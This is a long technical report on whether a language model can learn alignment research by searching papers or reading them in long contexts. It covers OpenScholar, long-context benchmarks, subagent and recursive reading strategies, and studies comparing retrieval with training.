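OpenScholar is the best-documented system that searches scientific literature and writes an answer from what it finds. *Synthesizing Scientific Literature with Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system retrieves passages from a datastore (the collection that a retrieval system searches) of 45 million open-access papers. It drafts an answer with citations, then criticises and revises the draft. To test it, the researchers built ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 expert-written questions from several sciences.

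A version of OpenScholar built on a small, 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 6% and PaperQA2 by 5.5% on correctness. PaperQA2 is an earlier agent from the research organisation FutureHouse that searches for papers, collects evidence from them and answers with citations. GPT-4o on its own fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar cited about as accurately as human experts.

The most informative comparison tests the same language model with and without OpenScholar's search and revision steps. Asai and colleagues report that adding these steps to GPT-4o improved its correctness by 12%. Experts preferred the combined system's answers to answers written by other experts 70% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may gain less.

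The questions ask what the literature has found, so these results concern recall and summary. Even for these tasks, the researchers stress that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026). OpenScholar's datastore is also a poor fit for alignment because it holds papers but not forum posts.

### Search tools for alignment

Several tools do cover the forum posts. Kirchner and colleagues used their 2022 dataset to build prototypes that search and compare articles, summarise long ones and display the field as a map of embeddings. The AISafety.info chatbot, which appeared as a prototype in December 2023, grew out of an earlier tool called AlignmentSearch. It follows the basic pipeline and links its answers to their sources. Readers can choose between three difficulty levels, which change the model's instructions but not the passages it receives.

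The chatbot also has a glossary that shows a one-sentence definition when a reader points at a piece of jargon in the answer, such as Goodhart's law. This helps readers understand terms the chatbot has already used, but it doesn't help a reader whose question lacks the right term.

The chatbot's search results depend on the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, whose maintainers warn that its LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. The dataset records how many comments a post received but not their text, so a search will probably miss objections raised in the comments. One user noticed that the dataset had not been updated and that the chatbot seemed to lack information about some of the field's websites.

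*AI Safety Chatbot* reports no evaluation of how often the tool finds the right passages or answers correctly. The team planned to find better ways to evaluate it and asked users to report errors. It logged all conversations but had no process for identifying which messages were meant as feedback. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up and advises readers to check the sources it cites. Checking them can expose unsupported claims, but it won't reveal relevant papers the search missed.

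## Reading whole papers and collections in a long context

Today's context windows hold about 80 papers, so for many questions a user can skip the search and give the model whole documents. This removes the risk that a poorly worded query will miss a relevant passage. The model may still overlook the passage, and long inputs make this more likely.

### How a model processes a long input

A language model processes its input in a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation known as attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to i and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

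a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m / √d), with the sum running over all m ≤ i

Here a_ij is the weight of token j, and d is the length of the key vectors. The layer then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. This lets a pronoun on the last page of a paper take on information from the noun it refers to, however far back the noun is.

An input of n tokens requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, so their number grows with the square of the length. A 12,000-token paper needs 72 million and a million-token input needs 500 billion, nearly 7,000 times as many for 83 times as much text. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) lists the resulting computation among the main drawbacks of long inputs. Developers reduce it by limiting how far back some layers can reach. For example, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Google's Gemma 4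 31B repeats a pattern of five layers that cover only a sliding window of recent tokens, followed by one that covers the entire input. Only ten of its 60 layers therefore make all the comparisons.

In a longer input, the relevant text also competes with more irrelevant text. Suppose one token matters and its score (the number inside the exponential) is 10 points higher than every other token's. It gets 69% of the attention weight among 10,000 tokens but only 2% among a million. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) attributes the decline in performance on tasks that draw on a whole document to this kind of dilution. A model can learn to compensate by giving the relevant token a larger lead, which in this example would have to be 14.6 points to restore the 69%.

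A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each token of its answer. For the same reason, developers can reuse a cache across requests only when the requests open with the same text.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. A model with 60 layers that stores 2,000 two-byte numbers per token in each layer would need 240 gigabytes for a million tokens, or about 40 gigabytes with Gemma's pattern of layers. This is one reason developers delete caches after a few minutes or hours. They also charge for storage. Writing a text to the cache costs a quarter more than ordinary input on both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Anthropic and TrustList. Reading it back costs so little that caching saves money by the second question. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*,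 calls the latest cut in OpenAI's price for cached input great news for long agent sessions.

### What passages leave out

A passage read on its own lacks the context that the rest of the paper provides. *LongR* (2026), which presents a method for training models to consult evidence in a long input, criticizes similarity search because a passage can match the question well and still lack the context needed to connect the evidence.

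A model might retrieve a passage from a study that might inform the test for goal misgeneralization in the complaints assistant. The passage reports that an agent kept its capabilities in a new setting. Three pages earlier, the paper may define "capabilities" as only moving and grasping, and its limitations section may say that the experimenters tried only one kind of object. A model that sees only the passage could easily overestimate how broadly the result applies.

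Some facts about a paper are not stated in any passage. For example, establishing that a study had no control for lost skill requires reading the whole paper, because no sentence is likely to mention the omission. Links between papers are also hard to retrieve. A forum post may criticise an experimental design without naming a paper that uses it, but a model with both the post and the paper in its input can detect that the criticism applies.

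Search can still help choose the documents. A program can find the ten best passages and insert the ten full papers they come from, which raises the input from 5,000 tokens to about 120,000. This brings back definitions and caveats that the passages left out, but any papers the search missed are still absent.

### Effective context length

A model's effective context length, the longest input with which it still does a given task well, can be much shorter than its context window. In 2025 Meta promoted a window of up to ten million tokens for a Llama 4 model, but The Decoder reported that the model ignored too much information in complex tasks to be useful.

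For years, the standard test was Needle in a Haystack, in which a model has to find one sentence hidden in a long text. Chroma, a company that sells search databases, called this a simple retrieval task and warned that near-perfect scores lead people to assume that models use their whole input equally well. It tested 18 models in 2025 and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even when they only had to copy a long run of repeated words. Chroma benefits if people distrust long inputs, but other researchers found similar declines.

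NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark from LMU Munich and Adobe Research, removes the words shared by the question and the needle, which make the needle easy to find. The text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make the connection while reading. NoLiMa defines effective length as the longest input at which a model keeps at least 85% of its score on short inputs. GPT-4o's effective length was 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of its window. Its score fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

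NoLiMa tested models that are now old, but its questions resemble a difficulty with alignment papers, where a relevant argument may share no terms with the problem. This mismatch makes search fail, and a model with the paper in its context may still miss the argument.

### Harder tests and current scores

MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) tests whether a model can distinguish near-identical texts in a long artificial conversation. In the eight-needle version, the user asks for the same thing eight times, for example a poem about tapirs, with many other requests in between. The model must reproduce one particular reply, such as the sixth, so it has to track the order of the replies as well as find the topic.

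GraphWalks fills the context window with a list of connections between nodes whose names are meaningless strings. In the "parents" task, the model must find every node that points to a given node. In the search task, it starts at one node and must list every node exactly N steps away, so missing one connection at the first step can make it miss several correct nodes later. GraphWalks scores the list with F1, which penalises both missing and wrong entries. If the correct answer has 20 nodes and the model lists 18, of which 16 are right, F1 is 2 × 16 / (18 + 20), or 84%.

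Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives scores for Mythos 5, which the company released to a small group of organisations in June 2026. The table below lists these scores alongside later results from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Test | Input length (tokens) | Model | Score (%) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphWalks parents | 256,000 | Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | Anthropic |
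| GraphWalks parents | 1 million | Claude Mythos 5 | 97.5 | Anthropic |
| GraphWalks search | 256,000 | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | Anthropic |
| GraphWalks search | 1 million | Claude Mythos 5 | 79.4 | Anthropic |
| GraphWalks search | 256,000 to 1 million | Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.2 | Google DeepMind |
| GraphWalks search | 256,000 to 1 million | GPT-6 Astra | 71.8 | Google DeepMind |
| GraphWalks search | 256,000 to 1 million | Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8 | Google DeepMind |
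| GraphWalks search | 256,000 to 1 million | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0 | Google DeepMind |
| MRCR, eight needles | 512,000 to 1 million | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | OpenAI |
| MRCR, eight needles | 512,000 to 1 million | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 | OpenAI |

Anthropic's and Google's GraphWalks figures are not comparable because Anthropic clarified the wording of the search task and corrected the scoring of questions whose right answer is an empty list. These changes may explain why the newer Claude models do worse in Google's table. Outside users cannot repeat Anthropic's million-token runs because the problems exceed the limit of its public service.

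Within one company's figures, the task affects scores as much as the context length does. When the context grew from 256,000 to a million tokens, Mythos 5's score fell by 2.5 points on the parents task and by almost 12 on the search task. GPT-6 Astra is close to perfect at picking out one of eight similar replies but far from perfect at following a chain of connections. Asking which papers respond to the critics of a proposal is more like the search task.

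Progress has been fast. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 21.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.7% on the GraphWalks search over 256,000 to a million tokens, according to hugobowne's notes in *Claude Mythos Preview*. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 96.2% suggests that this test, too, may soon be too easy for the best models. Small models remain much weaker. On eight-needle MRCR at just 128,000 tokens, the largest Gemma 4 model scored 66.4% and the next largest scored 44.1%, according to Hugging Face.

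Neither test requires the model to understand an argument. OOLONG, a benchmark from late 2025, comes somewhat closer by making the model classify many pieces of a long text and then count or compare them. A model would need the same ability to tell a user how many of 80 papers include a control for lost skill. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% on OOLONG at 128,000 tokens.

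### Long context compared with retrieval

In 2024 Google DeepMind's LOFT benchmark compared long-context models with specialised retrieval systems on the same questions, putting whole collections of up to a million tokens into the models' input. Models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro rivalled the retrieval systems without being trained for the task, but did poorly when a question required combining entries the way a database query does.

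Another Google study from that year, by Zhuowan Li and colleagues, found that reading the full text beat retrieval by 7.6% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 13.1% with GPT-4o. It also proposed a compromise in which the model first tries to answer from retrieved passages and reads the full text only if it judges them insufficient. This cut the cost by 65% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and kept most of the accuracy. *RAGSmith* (2025) similarly concludes from the literature that full reading can be more accurate, that retrieval is much cheaper, and that a system that chooses between them for each question can come close to the quality of full reading.

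LaRA, a 2025 benchmark from Alibaba researchers, tested 11 models on 2,326 questions about novels, academic papers and financial statements. Reading the full text scored about 2.4 points higher than retrieval with inputs of 32,000 tokens, but retrieval scored about 3.7 points higher at 128,000. Weaker models gained more from retrieval. We would expect this pattern if a model's effective context length determines which method works better, and effective lengths have grown a great deal since then.

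In the newest comparison, *LongR* tested its trained reader, which receives the whole text, against simple retrieval and two small models that search repeatedly. The reader had the best overall accuracy on LongBench v2, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. But *LongR* trained it specifically to use evidence in long inputs, so its lead reflects that training as well as having the whole text.

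The type of question probably matters more than any average. According to *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, long context works better when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and retrieval works better when the evidence is sparse and the search is accurate. A model needs only one passage to recall how a paper defines a term, but it needs most of ten papers to work out whether ten experiments used comparable definitions.

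Retrieval's cost advantage over long context is smaller than it used to be. At the price of new input, ten 500-token passages cost 1/200 as much as a full context window. But if a user asks many questions about the same texts, Claude Fable 5.2 can read the full window from its cache for 20 cents per question, compared with 4 cents for ten new passages. The token use of NVIDIA's agent on BRIGHT suggests that repeated search can even cost more than long context.

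### Collections larger than the window

When a collection doesn't fit, a system has to decide at every step which part of it the model sees. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this with an observation function Π. If x_t is the whole sequence of tokens so far, the model g sees only Π(x_t), and the next token extends the sequence:

x_(t+1) = x_t ∥ g(Π(x_t))

The sign ∥ means "followed by". Sliding windows, retrieval and summaries are different choices of Π. The paper requires that Π(Π(x)) = Π(x), so applying Π again to the visible text reveals nothing more. To recover a lost detail, a system must fetch it from the full record.

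The simplest method is compaction. When the window fills up, the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can drop details, such as why an attempted fix failed. Its coding tool Codex therefore lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across windows and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out. In a literature review, the model could then return to a paper it had read two windows earlier, but only if something prompted it to look.

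How useful a model's notes are depends on what it chooses to write down. Anthropic tested this with the card game Slay the Spire and found that keeping files of notes improved Claude Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved the older Claude Opus 4.8's. The game gives quick feedback on which notes were worth keeping, but a model reading alignment papers may not learn until much later that it left out an important caveat.

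Another method is to divide the reading among subagents. These are copies of the model that work in their own windows and report to a lead agent. Anthropic's system card compares several arrangements on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information on the web. A single Mythos 5 agent with compaction and up to ten million tokens scored 88.0%. A lead agent with long-lived subagents scored 93.3%, though such teams use more tokens. Ten equal agents that could message one another finished 2.7 times as fast as the single agent.

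In the highest-scoring arrangement, the subagents see only the lead's instructions, not the original task. If the lead asks for "experiments on goal misgeneralization" and doesn't mention controls, a subagent has little reason to report that a paper lacks them. In another version, the lead's only tool is starting subagents, so it relies entirely on their reports. BrowseComp suits this division of labour because one subagent can find the answer alone. When a conclusion depends on two papers that went to different subagents, their reports must contain enough detail to connect the papers.

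Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep the long text outside the model's input. The model writes code that examines the text, splits it and calls the model again on any piece, and those calls can make further calls. The method handled inputs more than ten times the size of the context window. With GPT-5, its median gain across four kinds of task was 26% over compaction and 13% over Anthropic's agent Claude Code, at a comparable cost. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* reports that the method also kept performing well at a million tokens on OOLONG, where models that read everything in one pass got much worse.

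Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason for such gains. They prove that any computable problem has a recursive breakdown in which each part needs exponentially less active context than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Methods that stay within a single sequence, such as summarising, cannot match this. But the theorem only guarantees that a suitable breakdown exists. They tested their approach on logic problems and Go positions, which have well-defined subproblems. Nobody has a comparable procedure for breaking down the question of whether an alignment proposal is sound.

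Recursion also limits the information that reaches the caller, because each call works in its own context and returns only its answer. An answer of "no control" could mean that the paper had none or that the call missed one described in unfamiliar words, and the caller can't distinguish the two.

### A plan for 14 million tokens

Suppose a team wants a model to use the whole core of the 2022 alignment literature, roughly 14 million tokens, to design the test for the complaints assistant. Because accuracy drops in inputs of a million tokens, the team could split the literature into 56 batches of 250,000 tokens, keeping documents that cite each other together where possible. Each batch would hold about 20 papers or 100 posts.

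In the first pass, a subagent reads each batch along with the full task description. It writes a 30-token line on each document that seems irrelevant. For each of the others, it writes 500 tokens on how the document defines its terms, what test it used, whether there was a control, other names for the idea, and which works it criticises. If a tenth of the documents get 500-token notes, the notes for the whole collection total about 219,000 tokens.

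In the second pass, one model reads all the notes together. It matches objections to the experiments they concern, lists the different terms for the same idea, and picks about 20 documents to read in full. Searching the original texts for the newly found terms can catch documents that the subagents dismissed.

In the third pass, the model reads the chosen documents, which total at most about 240,000 tokens, and writes the design with the original definitions and caveats in its input. Across the three passes, the model reads about 14.5 million tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, this would cost around $125, including the notes but not the model's reasoning.

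This plan has an advantage over search because a model reads every document in full at least once. A subagent that knows the task might recognise that the essay on evolution is relevant, as GPT-5.2 did with similarly oblique texts in OBLIQ-Bench.

The first pass is the weakest point, because a document that gets only a 30-token line will probably not be read again. The team can check the first pass by listing ten documents it already knows to be relevant and counting how many received full notes. Ten out of ten would be encouraging but far from conclusive, because a reader that catches only 74% of relevant documents would still catch all ten about one time in twenty.

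The model is also likely to miss links between documents. With random batches, two given documents have less than a 2% chance of being in the same batch, so the model can find nearly all of these links only if the notes preserve them. The team could avoid this by having the model read every pair of documents together. For example, they could split the collection into 28 parts of 500,000 tokens and pair each part with every other, which would take 378 full windows and cost about $3,000. That is affordable for an important question, but each reading would be at the length where models are least reliable.

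## What controlled experiments show about replacing training with retrieval

Putting a paper in a model's input is useful only if reading it there does some of what training on it would have done. A direct test would train copies of one model on different amounts of alignment research and give each copy the rest through search. Nobody appears to have run that experiment, but researchers have run similar ones on general web text, and one group removed an entire subject from a model's training data and then supplied it in context.

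### Early systems

*Generalization through Memorization* (2019) introduced nearest-neighbour language models. For every position in a collection of text, the system stores a vector that represents the preceding words, along with the token that came next. To predict a token, it finds the stored vectors closest to its current one and mixes what followed them with its ordinary prediction:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

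Here x is the text so far and y is a possible next token. p_LM is the model's prediction, and p_kNN gives higher probability to tokens that followed similar passages in the stored text. λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on p_kNN. The method predicted text significantly better than standard models.

Three later projects made retrieval look like a real alternative to larger models. DeepMind's RETRO (2022) searched about 1.7 trillion tokens and could match models with many more weights. Meta's Atlas, from the same year, learned new tasks from a few examples, and its developers could update its datastore without retraining it. On PopQA, a 2023 set of questions about famous and obscure subjects, models answered less accurately as subjects got more obscure, and search helped most with the obscure ones. The PopQA result is encouraging for a small literature, but each question asks only for a single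 fact.

*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) tested nearest-neighbour models on tasks ranging from judging the tone of a text to reasoning in several steps. The models did very well when patterns in the input were enough to settle the answer, but struggled to combine several pieces of information, even with perfect retrieval. This is weak evidence about current systems, because a nearest-neighbour model uses the passages it finds only to adjust the odds of the next token, whereas a model with the passages in its context window can reason about them.

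### Trading training data for a datastore

In the most careful study of the trade-off, *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same web corpus. Some held text the models had trained on, and others held text kept back from training. Each smaller datastore was a subset of the larger ones, so that only the size changed. For each question, a search added the five best passages to the model's input. The nine question sets covered school science, trivia, common sense and some multi-step reasoning.

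Singh and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D, R) = A(N/10⁹)^(−α) + B(D/10⁹)^(−β) + L₀ − C(N/10⁹)^(−δ) · ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) · ln(1 + ηR/10⁹)

L is the model's error, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore. The first three terms are an ordinary scaling law, in which error falls towards a floor L₀ as the model or its training data grows, with diminishing returns. A and B set how much model size and training data matter, and α and β set how quickly their contributions shrink.

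The last term is the benefit of retrieval. C sets its overall size, and η sets how soon it appears as the datastore grows. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more, and if ζ is positive, models with less training per parameter gain more. If both were zero, every model would gain the same amount.

Both constants were positive on seven of the nine question sets. For Natural Questions, which collects questions people typed into a search engine, δ was 0.604 and ζ was 0.258. Tripling a model's size with the same amount of training per parameter would therefore roughly halve the benefit of retrieval, and training a given model on ten times as much text would reduce the benefit by about 45%.

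The formula had an average error of 6.3% on results it had not been fitted to. A simpler version that gave every model the same benefit from retrieval had an error of 7.0%, and one with no retrieval term had an error of 9.2%. Retrieval clearly matters, but the evidence on how its benefit varies between models is weaker.

Most of the benefit came from fairly small datastores. With one datastore token per parameter (a billion tokens for a billion-parameter model), retrieval achieved a median of 91% of its largest observed gain. Datastores up to twenty times that size added little.

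### How many training tokens retrieval saves

Singh and colleagues also translated the benefit into training data. They took a model's error with retrieval, L*, and used the ordinary scaling law to work out how much training would have produced the same error without retrieval:

D_eff = 10⁹ · ((L* − L₀ − A(N/10⁹)^(−α)) / B)^(−1/β)

The number of training tokens saved per token in the datastore is then

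σ = (D_eff − D) / R

Suppose a model has trained on 20 billion tokens and searches a datastore of 2 billion. If it now does as well as it would have after 30 billion tokens of training, σ is (30 − 20)/2, or 5.

The table shows σ at three levels of training.

| Question set | 1 training token per parameter | 10 per parameter | 100 per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Challenge (hard school science) | 0.06 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
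| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.38 | 27.8 | 64.4 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.20 | 11.7 | 78.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.32 | 6.1 | −10.5 |
| Natural Questions (search-engine questions) | 0.23 | 2.7 | 13.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 7.9 | 0.95 | 105.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 678 | 1,217 | 1,951 |

Retrieval was a poor replacement for training in models trained on fewer than about 5 tokens per parameter (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4). Above that ratio, each token in the datastore typically replaced several training tokens.

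σ rises with training, even though less trained models gain more from retrieval, because early training is so productive that even a large gain from retrieval is worth few training tokens. Under the scaling law, the training needed for a given small improvement grows in proportion to D^(β+1). For Natural Questions, β is about 0.35, so after ten times as much training, the same improvement takes about 22 times as many tokens. Retrieval's contribution shrinks by 45% over the same range, so σ should rise about twelvefold. It rose from 0.23 to 2.7 between 1 and 10 tokens per parameter. A high σ therefore mostly reflects how little further general training would achieve.

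The very large figures for CommonsenseQA have a similar cause. More training barely reduced the error on those questions, so the formula equates even a tiny improvement with a huge amount of training. The measure also counts only tokens, not computation. Preparing the largest datastore took about twelve times as much computation as training the 30-million-parameter model, but only a quarter as much as training the largest model.

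### Likelihood and accuracy

The pattern reversed when Singh and colleagues measured accuracy. On all six multiple-choice sets for which they could fit accuracy, δ and ζ were both negative, meaning larger and more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval.

A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1% and a wrong option 2%. A passage on the right topic raises these to 5% and 10%. The correct option is now five times as likely, but the model still picks the wrong one. A large model might start at 10% for the correct option and 12% for the wrong one, and the passage might raise only the correct one, to 15%. The correct option is now 1.5 times as likely, and the model picks it. Singh and colleagues found that the reversal appears as soon as a measure compares the correct option with the wrong ones.

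Accuracy is the better measure for someone who wants help with research, because a model still answers wrongly if the probability it assigns to the correct answer has risen somewhat but remains low. The trend in accuracy favours large models, although the largest in the study was tiny by current standards.

### Searching text the model has already seen

A datastore can give a model new information or renewed access to old information. Singh and colleagues separated these effects by comparing datastores of unseen text with datastores of text from the model's own training. In models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, retrieving training text produced 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text. Evidently, these models had difficulty using much of their training text without retrieval. The extra gain from unseen text was largest in lightly trained models and approached zero as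 training increased.

Some of the improvements were corrections of single facts. One model, asked when the first Australian prime minister was elected, answered 1977 without retrieval and gave the correct answer of 1901 with it. Retrieval made little difference on arithmetic word problems, which already contain the facts needed to solve them. The search mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings for these problems.

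The result suggests that an alignment paper can be worth retrieving even if it was in the training data and the model has some memory of it.

### A large model with little exposure to one subject

Singh and colleagues varied the total amount of training, not the amount on one subject, so their threshold of 5 training tokens per parameter can't be applied directly to alignment, whether we count all of a model's training tokens or only those about alignment. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 per parameter, well above the threshold. Counting only the 118 million tokens in the current alignment dataset gives about 0.0003 per parameter, far below it.

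A model with only one training token per parameter has learned little about any subject and also has poor reading comprehension. A frontier model that has seen little alignment research has excellent reading comprehension but a gap in its knowledge. If poor comprehension is what limits retrieval in undertrained models, a frontier model should do much better with alignment papers than the threshold suggests. If the limit is a lack of background in the subject, it might not. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because none of its models combined excellent comprehension with a gap in knowledge.

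The finding about datastore size does not apply to alignment papers either. The datastores in the study were random samples of the web, and a random sample has to be large before it is likely to contain the answer to a given question. Alignment papers are all on the subject, so a collection of them can be far smaller than 405 billion tokens, which is one token per parameter for the largest Llama 3 model and more than 3,000 times the size of the alignment dataset. The fit also can't be used to judge very small datastores, because η reached the highest value the researchers allowed on every question set.

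The search was simple, with no reranker and only five passages, so better retrieval would probably help more. Singh and colleagues got better results on some factual questions when they put the correct answer into the search query, which shows that failed searches held the models back. But all nine question sets have fixed answers, so a good score on them would not show that a model can design the test for goal misgeneralization in the complaints assistant, even with every relevant paper.

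### Larger datastores and stronger models

Two other studies tested larger models. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, code, encyclopedias and scientific papers. Retrieving three passages per question raised the scores of Llama 2 7B, an older model with 7 billion parameters, from 64.1% to 77.0% on trivia questions and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions. The gains were smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects (45.8% to 49.3%), and on medical exam questions (36.6% to 39.4%).

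The same study gives the clearest sign that a model needs some general ability before retrieval can help with harder questions. Shao and colleagues compared the Pythia models with the OLMo models, which trained on more and better text. Retrieval helped both families similarly on factual questions, so even weak models could copy an answer from a passage. On MMLU and the medical questions, Pythia stayed close to chance even with 12 billion parameters and a large datastore, while OLMo improved consistently. This fits the accuracy result of Singh and colleagues and gives some reason to think that a strong general model could make good use of papers from a field it knows poorly.

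Shao and colleagues also tested datastores limited to one kind of text. On medical questions, general books raised the score of Llama 2 7B to 39.8%, while biomedical papers raised it to only 37.8%. The gap is small and the collection of books was four times as large, but the result is plausible because textbooks explain background that research papers leave out. An alignment datastore might similarly need introductions and course notes as well as papers, at least for models with little background in the field. Adding other material would not necessarily make retrieval worse, since the search tended to pick passages from the relevant domain even in the full mixed datastore.

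Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, let much larger models, from 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, search the data they had trained on. They estimated that, on average, a model without retrieval would have needed about five times as much training compute to reach the same MMLU score. This multiplier peaked at 7.2 for the second-smallest model and fell to 2.9 for the largest, whose score rose from 76.3% to 81.9% with retrieval. Retrieving training data thus still helped a model about 26 times the size of the largest one that Singh and colleagues trained, though the benefit was shrinking.

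The gains from retrieval were not simply largest in subjects full of facts and smallest in those that call for reasoning, as they should be if retrieval only helped with recall. Fang and colleagues found that retrieval helped as much as multiplying training computation by 6.2 in science and mathematics, but only by 2.5 in the humanities. In their smallest model, philosophy had one of the biggest gains, at almost 18 percentage points, and physics was close behind. Fang and colleagues suggest that some knowledge in these subjects may be hard to absorb in training, and that retrieved text may also give the model more to work with as it reasons. However, many philosophy questions on MMLU are about what a particular philosopher held, so the gain there does not show that retrieval improves philosophical argument.

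Their tests of Llama 3.1 8B show a sharper difference between recall and harder tasks. The table shows the model's scores with no documents and with reranked passages.

| Test | Without retrieval (%) | With retrieval (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.5 | 74.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.6 | 77.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.6 | 34.8 |

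Retrieval almost closed the gap on facts, but the model remained weak at graduate-level science. The gain in mathematics may be partly an artefact, because Fang and colleagues found 32% of the MATH-500 problems in common open training datasets. Retrieval still improved their own models considerably after they removed documents that overlapped with the problems.

SimpleQA scores depended heavily on which copy of Wikipedia was in the datastore. The score was 55.4% with a standard copy from 2023 and 69.0% with a newer copy that had better text extraction. Standard extractions often lose tables, bullet points and information boxes. The same problem can affect alignment papers, which often report results in tables. A model cannot report whether a study had a control for lost skill if the only evidence was in a table that the extraction program dropped.

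Models also seem to ignore some of the text they retrieve. In one comparison, roughly doubling the size of a model changed its answers to 39.7% of MMLU questions, while adding retrieval changed 28.1%. Fang and colleagues infer that when retrieval fails to help, it is more often because the model ignored the passages than because it followed misleading ones.

### With the right document supplied

When a model with retrieval answers wrongly, the search may have missed the document or the model may have misused it. Experiments can compare a closed-book condition, where the model gets no documents, with a retrieved condition, where it gets what a search finds. Adding a gold-context condition, where it gets exactly the documents that hold the answer, distinguishes the two causes of failure.

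*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, August 2026) compared all three. It tested nine models on 3,050 questions about 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Later documents amend earlier ones, so an answer that is right for one date can be wrong for another. The table shows results for GPT-5.2, which had the best average in the closed-book and gold-context conditions.

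| Task | Closed-book (%) | Retrieved (%) | Gold context (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding what one rule says | 41.8 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
| Finding which rule applied on a given date | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.3 |
| Explaining why a rule changed | 28.0 | 48.6 | 61.0 |
| Putting amendments in order | 25.7 | 31.4 | 66.2 |
| Answering despite a false premise | 1.8 | 21.5 | 26.7 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 35.4 | 57.1 | 68.5 |

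Every model improved with retrieval and improved further when given the right documents directly. On questions about a single rule, though, retrieval did as well as supplying the documents, because the search had to find only one clause and the model didn't have to read the rest of a document that could run to 169 pages. When the task was to put a series of amendments in order, the search often missed some of them, so supplying the full documents more than doubled the score.

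Questions about a research field can have the same structure. A later paper may narrow a definition, fail to reproduce a result or answer an objection, and the earlier paper will not mention this. A search for goal misgeneralization could easily return the original definition without the later work that refined it. Customs documents are easier in one respect, since an amendment states which text it replaces and from what date, which alignment papers rarely do.

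The models did worst on questions with a false premise, where a confident introduction stated the wrong version of a rule. Even with the correct documents in the same input, the best model answered correctly only 27.6% of the time. Similarly, if a researcher pastes an outdated definition into a request, the model could build on it even when a correct one is a few pages away.

The models were also better at detecting that a statement contained an error than at identifying the error. When Sobhani and colleagues altered one detail in a statement, the nine models flagged an average of 91% of the altered statements in the gold-context condition but correctly identified the changed detail in only 49%. They had flagged 79% with no documents, which suggests that much of the flagging came from a general tendency to flag statements.

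These experiments tested models well behind today's best on documents that mix Bangla and English and give dates in two calendars, so current models would probably score higher on alignment papers in English. The differences between tasks are more informative than the absolute scores, and they suggest that retrieval is far more reliable for finding a single statement than for tracing the history of an idea.

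### Removing one subject from training

Singh and colleagues left open what happens when a well-trained model lacks a single subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this, though its purpose was to find out whether developers could make openly available models safer by keeping a hazardous subject in biology out of the training data.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The strictest version removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a second program, which kept the harmless ones. The researchers replaced the removed text so that all the models had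 the same amount of training, about 80 tokens per parameter.

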